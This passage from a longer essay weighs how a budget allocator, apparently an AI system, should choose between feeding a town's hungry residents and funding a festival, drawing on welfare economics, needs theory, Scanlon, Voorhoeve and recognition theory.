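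On balance, most of this spending looks deliberate, which is a reason for an allocator to let adults choose rather than treat every dollar a poor family spends on a wedding as wasted. Atkin suggests giving people food vouchers instead of grain they don't like. The evidence is less relevant to the town's festival, because a family willing to sell grain to pay for a daughter's wedding might not be willing to give up food for an event organized by the council.

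### The town under willingness to pay

The town can spend $30,000 on the festival or on food for 300 people. Together, residents would pay $40,000 for the festival. The 300 people who would otherwise go unfed can pay only $60 each for a month's food, or $18,000 in total. An allocator adding up willingness to pay would fund the festival and also conclude that a $100 food package isn't worth its cost.

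This odd conclusion arises because willingness to pay depends on what people have. A hungry woman who offers $60 may be offering nearly everything she owns. The result would change if the town had already promised her the package and the allocator asked how much she would take to give it up. She might well refuse anything below $200. At that price the 300 packages are worth $60,000, more than the festival, although nobody's hunger or tastes have changed. Somebody therefore has to decide who is entitled to the food before the allocator does the sums.

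Other residents may also be willing to pay for their neighbours to eat. If each of the 9,000 who already have enough would give $2.50 a month, that would add $22,500 to the $18,000 and put food ahead by $500. Ending hunger in the town is itself a public good for anyone who cares about it, so an allocator that asks only the recipients what food is worth will underestimate its value.

The standard correction for poverty is to weight each person's dollars by income, using the Green Book formula with an exponent of 1.3. If the hungry have a fifth of the average income, their weight is 5 to the power 1.3, or about 8.1, and their $18,000 becomes about $146,000. The same weight applies to what the hungry would pay for the festival, but even if all 1,000 valued it at the full $4, which is unlikely, its total would rise only to about $68,000.

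The exponent measures how quickly an extra pound loses value as a person gets richer, and estimates of it differ. HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* lists values of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.5, and in February 2026 the Treasury was using 1.0 for discounting. In the town, the food is worth $90,000, $146,000 or $201,000 at these values, and the ranking is the same in each case. At an exponent of 1.3, food ranks above the festival whenever the hungry have less than about 54% of the average income, ignoring what the hungry would pay for the festival.

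Many economists still distrust the weights. In 1978 Arnold Harberger pointed out that they can justify extremely wasteful projects. With a weight of 8.1, it would be worth taking $8 from people on average incomes to deliver $1 to a hungry person, even if the other $7 was lost. It can also be hard to tell who ends up with a benefit. A better bus service for a poor district may raise its rents, and landlords then collect part of the gain. The Department for Transport's *The role of distributional weights in transport appraisal* (2026) covers how benefits pass from one market to another in this way.

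### Who pays for the festival

Harberger's critics and supporters can agree that the town has a better option than either budget. It can leave the $100,000 for food, so that all 1,000 hungry people still eat, and charge each resident 75% of what the festival is worth to him or her. That raises the $30,000 the festival costs. A resident who values the festival at $4 pays $3 and is $1 better off, and one who doesn't care about it pays nothing. If the town lets the hungry in free, and the festival is worth 40 cents to each of them, everyone else's share rises from 75% to less than 76%.

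Compared with spending everything on food and holding no festival, this plan makes nobody worse off and most people better off. It shows that whether the festival is worth having is separate from who should pay for it. The original budget looked bad because it cut food for the hungriest people in town to fund an event that others valued more.

Government appraisal also separates a policy's total benefit from who gains and loses. HM Treasury treats a tax or grant as a cost to one person and an equal benefit to another, so it cancels out of the total, but requires officials to show separately which groups end up better or worse off. Kaplow has long argued that governments should generally judge projects without weighting benefits by who receives them, and use taxes and transfers to deal with inequality.

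This only works if somebody actually makes the payments. A relief office with a fixed grant and no power to charge residents can't fund the festival this way, so every dollar it spends on the festival comes out of the food budget. An allocator scored on total willingness to pay would approve the festival regardless, because it gets the same score whether the winners compensate the losers or merely could. Economists call this standard the Kaldor–Hicks test. It is easier to defend for a government making thousands of decisions, whose gains and losses may roughly even out, than for an allocator that leaves the same 300 people without food every month.

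Charging people according to how much they say they value the festival also brings back the incentive to understate it. A flat charge of $3 would avoid this, but everyone who values the festival at less than $3 would pay more than it is worth to them. A town might do best with a rough substitute, such as charging for seats and stalls and asking local businesses to pay the rest.

### What people say they would pay

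All these sums depend on the $4 figure. For goods without a price, economists often use contingent valuation, a survey that describes a project and asks whether people would pay a stated amount for it, usually through a tax. Sports teams are a useful test of the method because many people who never attend a game say they take pride in the local team, and governments spend heavily on stadiums because of that pride.

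Johnson, Mondello and Whitehead (2007), in *The Value of Public Goods Generated by a National Football League Team*, surveyed residents of Jacksonville, Florida, about the Jaguars. They put the value of civic pride and similar benefits at no more than $36.5 million, far below the public subsidies that had brought the team to the city. Fenn and Crooker (2009), in *Estimating Local Welfare Generated by an NFL Team under Credible Threat of Relocation*, estimated that the Minnesota Vikings were worth about $700 million to residents across the state. Minnesota and Minneapolis later contributed roughly $500 million to a new stadium, less than that estimate, so the subsidy may have been worth it.

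Minnesota seems to be an exception. *The Impact of Professional Sports Franchises and Venues on Local Economies* (2023), a survey of the research by Bradbury, Coates and Humphreys, concludes that the benefits of hosting a team, including civic pride, tend to fall well short of what the public pays. Residents do value that pride, but usually at less than their governments spend on it. An AI system that learned the value of civic pride from past council budgets would therefore probably overestimate it.

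Even the survey figures may be too high, because respondents don't have to pay the amounts they state. Murphy and colleagues (2005), in *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, compared what people said they would pay with what they or similar people actually paid, and found a median ratio of stated to actual payments of 1.35. Dividing the town's $40,000 by 1.35 gives about $29,600, slightly less than the festival costs.

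*Valuing Public Goods: The Purchase of Moral Satisfaction* (1992), by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Jack Knetsch, raised a deeper worry. They telephoned people in the Vancouver area and asked one group what they would pay for better equipment and trained staff for disaster rescue. The median answer was $25. A second group was asked first about disaster preparedness in general, then how much of that sum should go to rescue equipment and staff, and the median for this part was $16. A third group started with environmental services as a whole, then narrowed to disaster preparedness and finally to rescue equipment and staff, for which the median was $1.

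Kahneman and Knetsch concluded that people were mostly paying for the satisfaction of contributing to a good cause, and that a small cause provides nearly as much satisfaction as a large one. As evidence, they found that people offered the most money for the causes that others considered most satisfying to give to. Critics replied that the descriptions were vague, and that people reasonably offer less for one item after considering everything else they could fund.

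On either reading, an allocator should present the festival, the monument and the vigil together with a limited budget, rather than ask about each in a separate survey and add up the answers. The same caution applies to the $2.50 that better-off residents would give to feed their neighbours. If they would offer that sum whether the town fed 300 people or 30, it measures their wish to help and reveals little about the value of each meal.

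### Votes that cost the voter almost nothing

A town could avoid surveys by holding a vote. The philosopher Loren Lomasky and the economist Geoffrey Brennan explain in *Democracy and Decision* (1993) why the result may not match what people would choose for themselves. A shopper who picks bread gets bread. A voter who picks the festival gets the festival only if most others do too, and her own vote almost never decides it. What she is certain to get is the satisfaction of having voted for something. In symbols, she votes for the festival if

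p × V + E > 0

where p is the chance that her vote decides the outcome, V is how much better or worse off the festival would make her, and E is how much more she likes expressing support for it than opposition.

V can matter very little. Suppose all 10,000 residents vote and each is equally likely to vote either way. One vote then has about a 1 in 125 chance of being decisive. For a hungry resident who would lose $60 worth of food if the festival won, the expected loss from voting for it is 48 cents. If each of the others has a 52% chance of voting for the festival, that chance falls to about 1 in 375,000 and the expected loss to less than a fiftieth of a cent, which a little pride in the town's founding day could outweigh.

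Expressive voting could also favour food, since voting to feed the hungry is an easy way to show compassion. A resident who would never give a neighbour $3 might happily vote for a $3 tax to help that neighbour. The theory predicts that people will tend to vote for whatever they like to be seen supporting, or like to see themselves as supporting.

However, the experimental evidence that people vote more generously when their own vote is less likely to matter is weak. In Tyran's *Voting When Money and Morals Conflict* (2004), participants voted on whether to tax everyone in the room and give the money to charity. They did not reliably show this pattern, and seemed more influenced by how they expected others to vote.

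An allocator could make residents face the trade-off by giving each of them control over $10 of the $100,000 budget. Someone who assigned her $10 to the festival would know that she was taking a tenth of a food package away from a neighbour. The festival would go ahead if 3,000 people did so. Some residents who wanted the festival would still put their $10 towards food and hope that others funded it, so the result would probably understate how much they valued it.

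## The case for meeting needs first

People who put needs first can accept that a hungry man may want a wedding or a monument more than another meal, but they deny that the strength of his wish determines what others owe him. In the town, they would feed all 1,000 hungry residents before spending anything on the festival, even though the festival scores higher on both reported satisfaction and total willingness to pay.

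### The man who wants a monument

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon (1975), in *Preference and urgency*, asked how to compare what a policy does for different people. He called a standard for this subjective if it relies only on those people's preferences, and objective otherwise. His best-known example is a problem for subjective standards. A man would go without a decent diet to build a monument to his god, so he ranks the monument first. Scanlon thinks the man still has a stronger claim on strangers for help in getting enough to eat than for help with the monument, even if both would require the same sacrifice from them. He calls the strength of a person's claim on others' help its "urgency", which depends on the interest at stake and not on how much the person wants the help.

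This doesn't imply that food would be better for the man. Someone spending the man's own money on his behalf should probably buy the stone for the monument. But a stranger who gives something up for him needs a reason of her own. She can see why hunger is bad for him without sharing his religion, while the monument's importance depends on a faith she may think mistaken. An allocator that spends public money on one resident instead of another is more like the stranger than like someone spending the man's money for him.

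The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* recounts an example from the philosopher James Griffin that counts against putting needs first. A group of scholars can have either a bigger library or exercise equipment for their health, and they prefer the library. Exercise is arguably a need and the library only something they want, but it would be odd to insist on the equipment. That seems right if a donor has already set the money aside for the scholars, since overruling them would make them worse off in their own view and nobody better off (the kind of result Kaplow and Shavell warn against in their proof). It is less clear if the scholars are competing with other people for the money. Patients who lost their hospital beds because the money went to the library would have a fair complaint, however much the scholars wanted it.

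### Food or cash?

In *TM Scanlon is wrong about in-kind benefits and you might be too*, the policy writer Matt Bruenig disputes the use of the monument case as an argument for giving poor people goods instead of money. He regards a cash transfer as income that already belongs to the recipient, like a wage, rather than as aid. If spending income on a religious monument is bad, he argues, it is just as bad when a rich man does it, and the government should ban it for everyone.

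Bruenig is right that urgency doesn't justify giving people food parcels instead of money. A council could use urgency to decide that the man should get $100, the price of a month's food, and then let him spend it on stone for his monument. But the suggestion of a ban misses Scanlon's point, because we can think strangers have little duty to pay for a monument without thinking it is wrong to build one.

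Bruenig's reply also doesn't justify paying for the town's festival. When the allocator pays for it, 300 hungry people get neither food nor cash, and nobody has asked them whether they would rather have the festival. If the relief money is their income, the allocator has taken $100 from each of them to entertain the whole town. His argument is therefore about what form help should take, and an allocator still needs a standard, such as urgency, for deciding how much each person should get.

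The two views do give different answers if the man spends his $100 on stone and is hungry again two weeks later. On Bruenig's view, the town has paid him what was his. Someone who cares about needs will say that his hunger gives him some further claim, though perhaps a weaker one. His children's claim is no weaker, since they didn't choose the stone.

### What counts as a need

Scanlon conceded that the reasons for preferring an objective standard seemed inconclusive and possibly circular. If food is more urgent than a monument only because we believe that people owe each other food, its urgency can't explain why they owe it. Theories of need are meant to avoid this circularity by starting from harm.

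The political theorist Brian Barry doubted that this could work, because he thought "she needs X" was always short for "she needs X in order to do Y", so only the importance of Y matters. The philosopher David Wiggins replied that some needs already include a purpose, which is avoiding harm. A person needs food, whatever her other aims, because she will come to harm without it. Wiggins called a need "vital" if going without would cause grave harm, the need is hard to change, and almost nothing else could take the place of what is needed.

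Colton thinks Wiggins's definition of need conflicts with how we ordinarily talk about needs. On that definition, a person needs something only if she has it in every realistic future in which she escapes harm. Suppose she wakes at sunset in a cold desert, wearing shorts. A campfire, warm clothes or a dune buggy would each save her, so the definition implies that she doesn't need any of them in particular, only "something that will keep you warm or take you to safety". For an allocator, this general description may be more useful, since it is a reason to score whether people are warm or fed rather than how many blankets or packages they received.

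Colton also points out that people need protection from harms that may never happen. Most people who go without a vaccine in a given year might stay well, but they still need it. A need metric that counts only those who are hungry or ill today would assign no value to vaccines or flood defences.

Lists of needs vary in length. Len Doyal and Ian Gough start from two basic needs, physical health and the mental competence to make choices. From these they derive a longer list that includes clean water, housing, health care and economic security, and they suggest ways to measure each. David Braybrooke asks what people require to act as citizens, parents, householders and workers. His list includes companionship, recreation and social recognition, so a festival might serve a need on it. Others would add self-respect. A town that adopts a needs floor has to decide which of these needs it covers.

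In the 1970s and early 1980s, international development agencies based policy on such lists, which became known as the basic-needs approach. Reader, in *A Philosophy of Need*, cites work for the World Bank by Paul Streeten, Frances Stewart and others that led to the book *First Things First*. The economist Amartya Sen objected that the approach focused too much on commodities. He proposed looking at people's "functionings", which are what they actually do and are, and at their "capabilities", which are the functionings they could achieve if they chose. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, but only the person fasting has the capability to be well nourished.

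For the town, this would change how the allocator scores cash. If it gives a hungry woman $100 in place of a food package, she may spend part of it on her son's school fees and not eat enough. A capability metric still counts her as provided for, because she could have eaten properly, but a count of people who ate enough leaves her out. The capability metric suits adults better than children, because a child whose mother could have bought food but didn't is still hungry. In some cases, nobody gains from having a choice either. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of a village that gets clean water and has no reason to keep its polluted well open as an alternative.

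Some capabilities are trivial, such as being able to buy a sports car, so an allocator can't simply maximize the number of capabilities people have. Martha Nussbaum listed ten that she considered essential to a life with dignity. Making such a list takes much the same work as listing needs, and the two approaches end up similar.

The economist James Tobin (1970), in *On Limiting the Domain of Inequality*, discussed a related view that requires no theory of need. "Specific egalitarianism" holds that society should share certain goods more equally than income. Many people who tolerate large inequalities in boats and furniture object to the same inequalities in food, basic shelter or medical care. There is also a practical case for rationing a good when its supply is fixed, as often happens in wartime. If the town has only so much grain, giving hungry people extra cash will partly just raise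 the price of grain, and a ration won't.

### The transmitter room

An urgent claim can lose if the allocator adds up enough weaker claims against it. Scanlon's later book *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998) addresses this with a case that Bertram quotes in *Philosophers and the World Cup* (2006). Jones is trapped in the transmitter room of a television station. Equipment has crushed his hand, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, rescuers would have to turn off the transmitter for fifteen minutes during a World Cup match that many people are watching and that has an hour left. His injury won't get worse if they wait.

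Suppose Jones's hour of pain is 100,000 times as bad as one viewer's missing fifteen minutes of football. Simple addition then favours leaving him there if more than 100,000 people are watching, and a World Cup match has many millions of viewers. Scanlon thought this was plainly the wrong answer. (Bertram, writing during the 2006 tournament and perhaps not entirely seriously, doubted that most people would agree.)

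Scanlon's 1998 solution was to compare objections one person at a time. Jones has a far stronger complaint about waiting than any single viewer has about missing part of the match, and no viewer experiences the viewers' combined loss. The same method rules out the town's festival, because a resident who goes unfed loses a month's food, worth 1.0 in satisfaction, while each well-fed resident would lose only 0.1 without the festival.

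In *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism*, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued that this was the wrong way to protect people like Jones. He imagined doctors choosing whom to treat among patients aged 25. In one version, everyone will die at 30 without treatment. The doctors can give one man, Jack, 40 more years, or give Jack and a million others 5 more years each. Comparing people one at a time favours giving Jack the 40 years, because nobody else would lose as much as he would. Parfit thought this conclusion was clearly false, and that 5 years each would be better even if only six or seven others got them.

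In another version, only Jack will die at 30, and the others will live to 70 anyway. Parfit thought it fairly plausible to give Jack his 40 years rather than give twenty others 5 more years each. The gains are the same size as before, but Jack is now much worse off than the others. Parfit concluded that utilitarians are right to count numbers but wrong to ignore how benefits are distributed. He would give stronger claims to people who are worse off.

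Extra weight for the worse off can protect the hungry in the town, but the weight required rises as the rest of the population grows. If the town grows from 10,000 residents to 100,000 and the number of hungry people stays at 1,000, the weight their points need before the all-food budget wins rises from 4.5 to almost 50. Any fixed weight will therefore fail to protect them if the town is large enough.

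In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) now accepts that his ban on adding up claims was a mistake. He says a rescuer who can save either one stranger or five has to save the five, because otherwise some people's reasons make no difference to the decision. But he thinks reasons add up only if they are relevant to the decision. The viewers' enjoyment matters to the television company, he says, because the company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match and may have taken their money for it. Relieving Jones's pain is a good enough reason to disappoint that expectation, so the company is no longer obliged to keep the match on and the viewers have no claims to add up. If the company only wants to do routine maintenance, it still has its obligations to the viewers and should pick an hour when few people are watching.

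A council that has promised a founding-day festival is in a similar position. On Scanlon's account, it may cancel the festival to feed people, but it shouldn't close the square that day for repaving. The account is less helpful in new cases, because Scanlon has no general test of relevance and admits that relevance is broadly a moral question.

### A middle view

In *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (2014), the philosopher Alex Voorhoeve proposed a more definite rule, which he calls Aggregate Relevant Claims. A person's claim is stronger the more she would gain from help and the worse off she would be without it. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim competing with it. The allocator chooses the option that satisfies the greatest total of claims that count, weighted by strength.

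Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, applies the rule to a public health manager with a fixed budget. Under it, the manager should prevent paraplegia in a large enough number of people rather than save one young person's life, but should never let that person die to spare any number of people a mild headache. To tell the cases apart, Voorhoeve imagines each person choosing between her own interest and a stranger's, while favouring herself as much as morality allows. She may let the stranger die to save herself from paraplegia but not to avoid a headache, so headaches don't count against a life.

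Voorhoeve reports an online survey of 532 people in which 63.9% gave this pair of answers. Another 31.2% thought that no number of cases of either condition could outweigh a life, and only 4.9% thought that enough headaches could. Most respondents were philosophers or philosophy students, many of them probably interested in this question, so the figures are weak evidence about the general public. There is also some evidence from a real budget. In 1990 officials in Oregon ranked treatments for Medicaid, the American health programme for people on low incomes, by cost-effectiveness. The public was outraged that the ranking put capping teeth ahead of treating terminal appendicitis.

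A resident who had to choose once between going to the festival and giving a hungry stranger a month's food could hardly insist on the festival. Under Voorhoeve's rule, festival claims therefore don't count against hunger, however large the town is. Some other symbolic goods probably would count. Many people think a woman may spend her savings on her father's funeral even if the money could have fed a stranger. If they are right, enough funerals could outweigh some people's hunger.

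Awkwardly, the rule can make the choice between two options depend on a third that the allocator won't choose. Suppose a lost finger counts against paraplegia but not against death. The manager can save one life, prevent 1,000 cases of paraplegia or save a billion fingers, and each larger group outweighs the next smaller one wherever its claims count. With all three options available, the fingers don't count because a life is at stake, so the manager prevents the paraplegia. If the manager can no longer save the life, the fingers count again and the manager saves them instead.

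Voorhoeve compares this to a promise. You may keep your spare room empty, but not once a friend asks for the bed you once promised him. You may still turn him down to house an asylum seeker. His request changes what you should do even though he doesn't get the room.

Others find it harder to accept that, when the harms are compared two at a time, preventing the loss of the fingers takes priority over preventing the paraplegia, which takes priority over preventing the death, which takes priority over preventing the loss of the fingers. Privitera (2017), in *Aggregate Relevant Claims in Rescue Cases?*, argues that Voorhoeve hasn't solved the problems that such cycles create. Patrick Tomlin's *On Limited Aggregation* criticizes the rule as inconsistent, and Mann, in *The relevance view*, defends the general approach against him. The cycle matters for an optimizer because no system of scores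 can rank three options in a circle. Its designers would have to make it consider all the options together, discard the claims that don't count, and then add up the rest.

### The town under a needs floor

A needs floor is simpler. With $100,000, the town feeds all 1,000 hungry residents and postpones the festival. With $130,000, it can also hold the festival. With $115,000, it could save the extra $15,000 and hold a festival every second month. A floor differs from maximizing the share of people fed because, once everyone has enough, the allocator can divide what remains by another measure, such as WELLBYs or willingness to pay.

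The floor also makes the decision less sensitive to bad data. The town no longer needs to measure how much the festival or a month's food raises satisfaction, which is hard. It still has to find out who is hungry, which is also hard but doesn't require comparing people's feelings.

If there isn't enough food for everyone, "needs first" can mean several things. Suppose Ana is 1,000 calories a day short of an adequate diet, Ben is 500 short, and the town has 600 to give them.

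| Rule | Ana gets | Ben gets | Ana still lacks | Ben still lacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to need | 400 | 200 | 600 | 300 |
| Leave equal shortfalls | 550 | 50 | 450 | 450 |
| Fully feed as many people as possible | 100 | 500 | 900 | 0 |

An allocator scored on the share of residents with enough to eat would follow the last rule. It would help people just below the line and neglect those furthest below it, while most supporters of a floor want nearly the opposite. Scoring it on the size of the remaining shortfalls, with more weight on the largest, would avoid this.

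### The last ten residents

Now suppose the town has $129,000. Feeding 990 of the hungry costs $100 each, for a total of $99,000. The other ten live on remote farms and cost $3,000 each to feed, so the remaining $30,000 will pay for either their food or the festival. A town that gives needs strict priority still feeds the ten.

By the satisfaction metric, the food is a terrible buy, because it adds 10 points while the festival adds 1,000. To match the festival, a month's food would have to add 100 points for each of the ten. The scale stops at 10, so no correction to the survey could change the result. Giving extra weight to the worse off doesn't help much either, because a point for one of the ten would have to count more than 111 times as much as a point for anyone else.

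The result could change if hunger killed someone. The festival is worth about 83 WELLBYs. Twelve more years of life at a satisfaction of 7 are worth 84, if we treat 0 on the scale as no better than not being alive. An allocator that counted lost years this way would feed the ten if it expected even one of them to die without the food. But if they would only be hungry and miserable for a month, the disagreement is purely moral. Voorhoeve's rule, like strict priority, favours feeding them, since festival claims don't count against hunger.

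Voorhoeve's rule and a strict floor would lead to different choices if the town could instead use the $30,000 to treat 300 people with severe toothache. Toothache that bad might well be serious enough to weigh against a month's hunger, and 300 cases could then outweigh ten. A strict floor that covered only food would still favour the ten hungry people. Voorhoeve's rule therefore lets an allocator refuse very expensive cases when the money would meet many other people's serious needs, but not when it would fund a festival.

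### Can needs absorb the whole budget?

If helping ten people at $3,000 each comes before the festival, so presumably does helping one person at $30,000. Critics call this the bottomless pit, because a town that gave needs strict priority might never finish meeting them and so never hold another festival. The problem is most obvious in medicine. Researchers keep finding new and expensive ways to prolong life, so a health service could spend any budget on real needs and still have patients waiting. Adding the needs of people in other countries makes the problem far worse.

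One reply is that a floor only requires that people have enough. The need for food is easy to satisfy, because the town can buy 1,000 packages and stop. Roger Crisp adds a second threshold, so that minor needs, such as relief from a headache, wait until the town has dealt with serious ones. Neither threshold limits the cost of keeping a very sick person alive, and Crisp says the key question for anyone who holds this view is where the threshold falls.

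Scanlon suggests another limit in a recent paper. He argues that we should judge a principle by what it would be like to live under it, rather than by the benefits and burdens of a single act. A sacrifice that may matter little once can take over a person's life when a rule requires it again and again. This may be why most people don't think it wrong to buy a concert ticket while strangers go hungry, but would condemn someone who walked past a drowning child to get to the concert on time.

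The effect on the town depends on who the last ten are. Suppose they are a different ten each month, picked at random from the 10,000 residents. Over 50 years, the average resident would be among them for 0.6 of a month. Feeding the ten every time would save her 0.6 points of satisfaction but deprive her of 600 festivals, worth 60 points, so she has good reason to accept a rule that lets the festival go ahead. Ronald Dworkin similarly proposed deciding how much health care a state should provide by asking what insurance most people would buy if they didn't know their own future medical needs. Presumably they would not spend all their money on insurance.

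If the last ten are the same farmers every month, the average is misleading. Each of them loses 600 points over 50 years and gets 60 back from festivals. They could reasonably reject the rule even though most residents came out ahead.

Limited priority is a compromise in which the town could put food before festivals up to, say, $1,000 per person per month. The social policy scholar Paul Spicker offers some support for this, since he treats needs as claims on services and thinks that a greater need comes first only if it also makes a different and stronger claim. Under a $1,000 limit the ten go hungry, so the town has to be willing to defend that figure to them. It should at least look for a cheaper solution first, such as paying for a shared food store near the farms or helping the farmers to move. Scanlon makes a similar point about a man who repeatedly has to rescue children from the same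 pond, and who has reason to press for a fence or a lifeguard.

The town could also reserve a fixed share of its budget for things other than needs. A 5% share of $129,000 is $6,450 a month, enough for a festival every five months. The remaining $122,550 would feed the 990 and seven of the ten. Three people would go without food each month to pay for the festivals, and the council would have to decide openly whether that was acceptable.

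A festival that raises more than it costs doesn't conflict with meeting needs, so even a strict needs floor would allow it. Critics of Voorhoeve's rule point out that health services treat minor ailments while other patients are dying. He replies that people may be willing to pay more for a service that also covers their minor complaints, in which case treating those complaints takes nothing from the dying. Similarly, a founding-day festival that cost $30,000 and raised $35,000 for the relief fund would leave an extra $5,000, enough to feed another 50 people at $100 each.

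## The case that symbolic goods are needs or serve them

A town can agree to meet needs before paying for anything else and still disagree about what people need. Braybrooke's list of needs includes social recognition, and several philosophers and economists count respect as a need alongside food and shelter. If they are right, a needs floor should cover some symbolic goods. People often confuse the claim that respect is a need with the claim that good morale helps people get food, health care or an income.

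The two claims require different evidence. If respect is a need, a town that humiliates its hungry residents harms them even if it feeds them all. If respect matters only because it helps people get fed, the town should count how many more people eat because of it, and stop funding it if none do.

### The linen shirt

When discussing taxes on everyday goods in *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith included among the necessaries whatever custom makes it "indecent for creditable people, even of the lowest order, to be without". The Greeks and Romans had lived comfortably without linen, but in most of the Europe of Smith's day a labourer would have been ashamed to appear in public without a linen shirt, because others would assume that only very bad conduct could have made him so poor. Custom also made leather shoes a necessary for both men and women in England, for men only in Scotland,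 and for neither in France.

A woollen shirt would have kept the labourer just as warm, but he needed linen because of what his neighbours would think of him without it. The linen shirt was therefore partly a symbolic good. An allocator that bought him the cheapest warm clothing could keep him from freezing and still leave him too ashamed to go out and look for work.

*Poor, Relatively Speaking* (Sen, 1983) argues that the capability to appear in public without shame is the same everywhere, while the goods it requires vary. Needs of this kind may seem to have no limit, since customs change as people get richer. Sen agreed that it would be absurd to call someone poor for being able to buy only one Cadillac a day when the neighbours can buy two. But the labourer needs to be free of shame, not less ashamed than other people, and everyone in town can be free of shame at once.

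In this way the shirt differs from competitive spending on weddings, where one family can rise in rank only if another falls. Costs could still rise, because once every labourer has a linen shirt, people may start to expect a better one. An allocator might do better to remove the cause of shame, as a school does when all its pupils wear the same plain uniform.

### Self-respect and recognition

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls argued that a just society has to distribute "primary goods" fairly. These are things people want whatever else they want, such as liberties, opportunities and income. He thought self-respect was perhaps the most important of them. He defined it as a person's sense that her plans are worth carrying out and her confidence that she can carry them out. Without it, she may see no point in doing anything.

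Rawls wrote of the "social bases" of self-respect because a government can't hand out self-respect itself. The main one is equal citizenship, in which the law publicly gives everyone the same basic rights. He also thought people need associations where others value what they do. His account supports a town choir, or a relief office that treats applicants as fellow citizens, more than it supports a monument, and it gives little support to medals, which single out a few people.

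The philosophers Nancy Fraser and Axel Honneth debated how respect relates to money in *Redistribution or Recognition?* (2003). Fraser thinks justice requires both and that neither reduces to the other. A black banker on Wall Street can be rich and still lack the standing to get a taxi to stop for him. A skilled white worker can lose his income when a merger closes his factory, even though his standing is intact. Fraser's test of justice is whether people can take part in social life as peers. Honneth thinks recognition is more basic. He argues that people need love, legal respect and esteem for their contributions in order to develop a secure sense of who they are, and that disputes over pay are largely disputes over whose contributions count. Care workers earn little, for example, partly because people assume caring comes naturally to women.

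The disagreement affects what an allocator should measure. Honneth starts from people's experience of disrespect, so a survey about shame would be useful evidence. Fraser looks at whether rules and institutions rank some people below others, even if those people don't feel hurt. A woman who has got used to contempt at the relief office may report no shame, but by Fraser's standard the contempt would still count against the office.

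Neither view makes every symbolic good a need. Shame that stops a man from leaving his house or collecting food plausibly causes serious harm, but the loss of a founding-day festival usually doesn't. Even when respect is a need, it can be less urgent than hunger, so a council that spent its food money on a more dignified waiting room would probably have its priorities wrong.

### Telling recognition from placation

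It may cost a town less to make residents feel respected than to treat them with respect. In *Human Scale Development* (1991), the Chilean economist Manfred Max-Neef offered a way to tell the difference. He listed nine needs that he thought all people share: subsistence, protection, affection, understanding, participation, idleness, creation, identity and freedom. Cultures differ in their "satisfiers", the goods, customs and institutions through which people meet these needs. On this account, food satisfies the need for subsistence but is not itself a need.

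Max-Neef sorted satisfiers by what they do to the need in question and to the other eight. The examples from the town are invented.

| Kind of satisfier | Effect | Max-Neef's example | Example in the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synergic | Meets one need and helps to meet others | Breastfeeding | A kitchen that hungry residents help to run |
| Singular | Meets one need and leaves the others alone | A food programme | A food parcel |
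| Inhibiting | Overdoes one need and makes others harder to meet | Paternalism | An official who plans recipients' meals for them |
| Pseudo-satisfier | Gives a false sense of having met a need | Status symbols | A "day of the citizen" held by a council that ignores complaints |
| Violator | Destroys the chance of meeting a need while claiming to meet it | Censorship | A ban on complaints, to keep spirits up |

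Max-Neef classed sports spectacles as singular satisfiers, which meet only one need, in this case leisure. He classed charity as a pseudo-satisfier, which only appears to meet a need, in this case subsistence. A festival could therefore meet the need for leisure well and still be placation if the council holds it because residents are demanding food or a say in the budget.

To apply the test, an allocator has to name the need and check whether people's situation has changed in that respect, regardless of how they feel about it. If the need is participation, the allocator could count how many of the residents' proposals the council adopted. A satisfaction metric isn't enough on its own, because a pseudo-satisfier raises satisfaction by definition. The test also leaves a lot to judgment. Max-Neef had communities classify their own satisfiers in workshops, and people in two workshops could classify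 the same parade differently.

Honneth later proposed a sharper test in *Recognition as Ideology* (2007). He was concerned with praise that makes people content with a subordinate role, as when husbands and advertisers praised women for being good housewives. He argued that recognition is genuine only if it comes with the material and institutional changes needed to fulfil it. In the spring of 2020, people across Britain applauded health workers from their doorsteps each Thursday evening. These neighbours were presumably sincere, but they had no control over pay. In March 2021 the government, which did, proposed a 1% rise for health service staff in England, and many nurses took this as a sign that the official praise had been worth little.

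Another way to check for recognition is to look at how an office treats people. IDinsight's *The Dignity Report* (2022) starts from the view that everyone has dignity, whatever their rank or behaviour. In its view, aid agencies show respect by giving people choices, treating them as equals and representing them. It urges agencies to routinely measure how respectful they are and to make any trade-offs against respect consciously.

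### A queue that keeps people away

The town's food programme shows how a symbolic change can feed people. Suppose hungry residents have to queue for packages in the main square, and 200 of the 1,000 are too ashamed to do it. The town feeds 800 people and has $20,000 left over. If it spends $10,000 on private home delivery instead of food, it can afford 900 packages. Residents claim all of them, so 100 more people eat.

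If 1,000 people would accept delivery, switching to it feeds more people as long as it costs less than $20,000. If it costs $10,000, it feeds more people only if the queue was keeping more than 100 away. That would leave 900 packages for 1,000 applicants, and the 100 who go without could include some who used to queue. The town can reduce this problem by delivering only to those who won't queue. If delivery costs about $11 a package, the town could then feed 980 people, provided a van at the door doesn't become as embarrassing as the queue.

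An allocator that measures hunger by the length of the queue would miss the problem and conclude that only 800 people were hungry and that it had $20,000 to spend on something else.

Queueing can even score higher than private delivery on a satisfaction metric. An allocator maximizing total satisfaction would still buy the festival, which leaves money for 700 packages, and the 800 people willing to queue would take them all. Private delivery would cut the number of packages to 600 and the total gain from 1,700 points to 1,600, unless the survey recorded at least 100 points of relief from shame. The argument that protecting dignity helps get people fed therefore works only for an allocator that is trying to feed everyone.

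Some economists would defend the queue on different grounds. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser argued in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that an unpleasant or demeaning application process can direct aid to those who need it most, because people with less need won't put up with it. This would justify the queue if the 200 who stay away were the least hungry. But shame may depend more on pride, or on how recently someone became poor, than on hunger.

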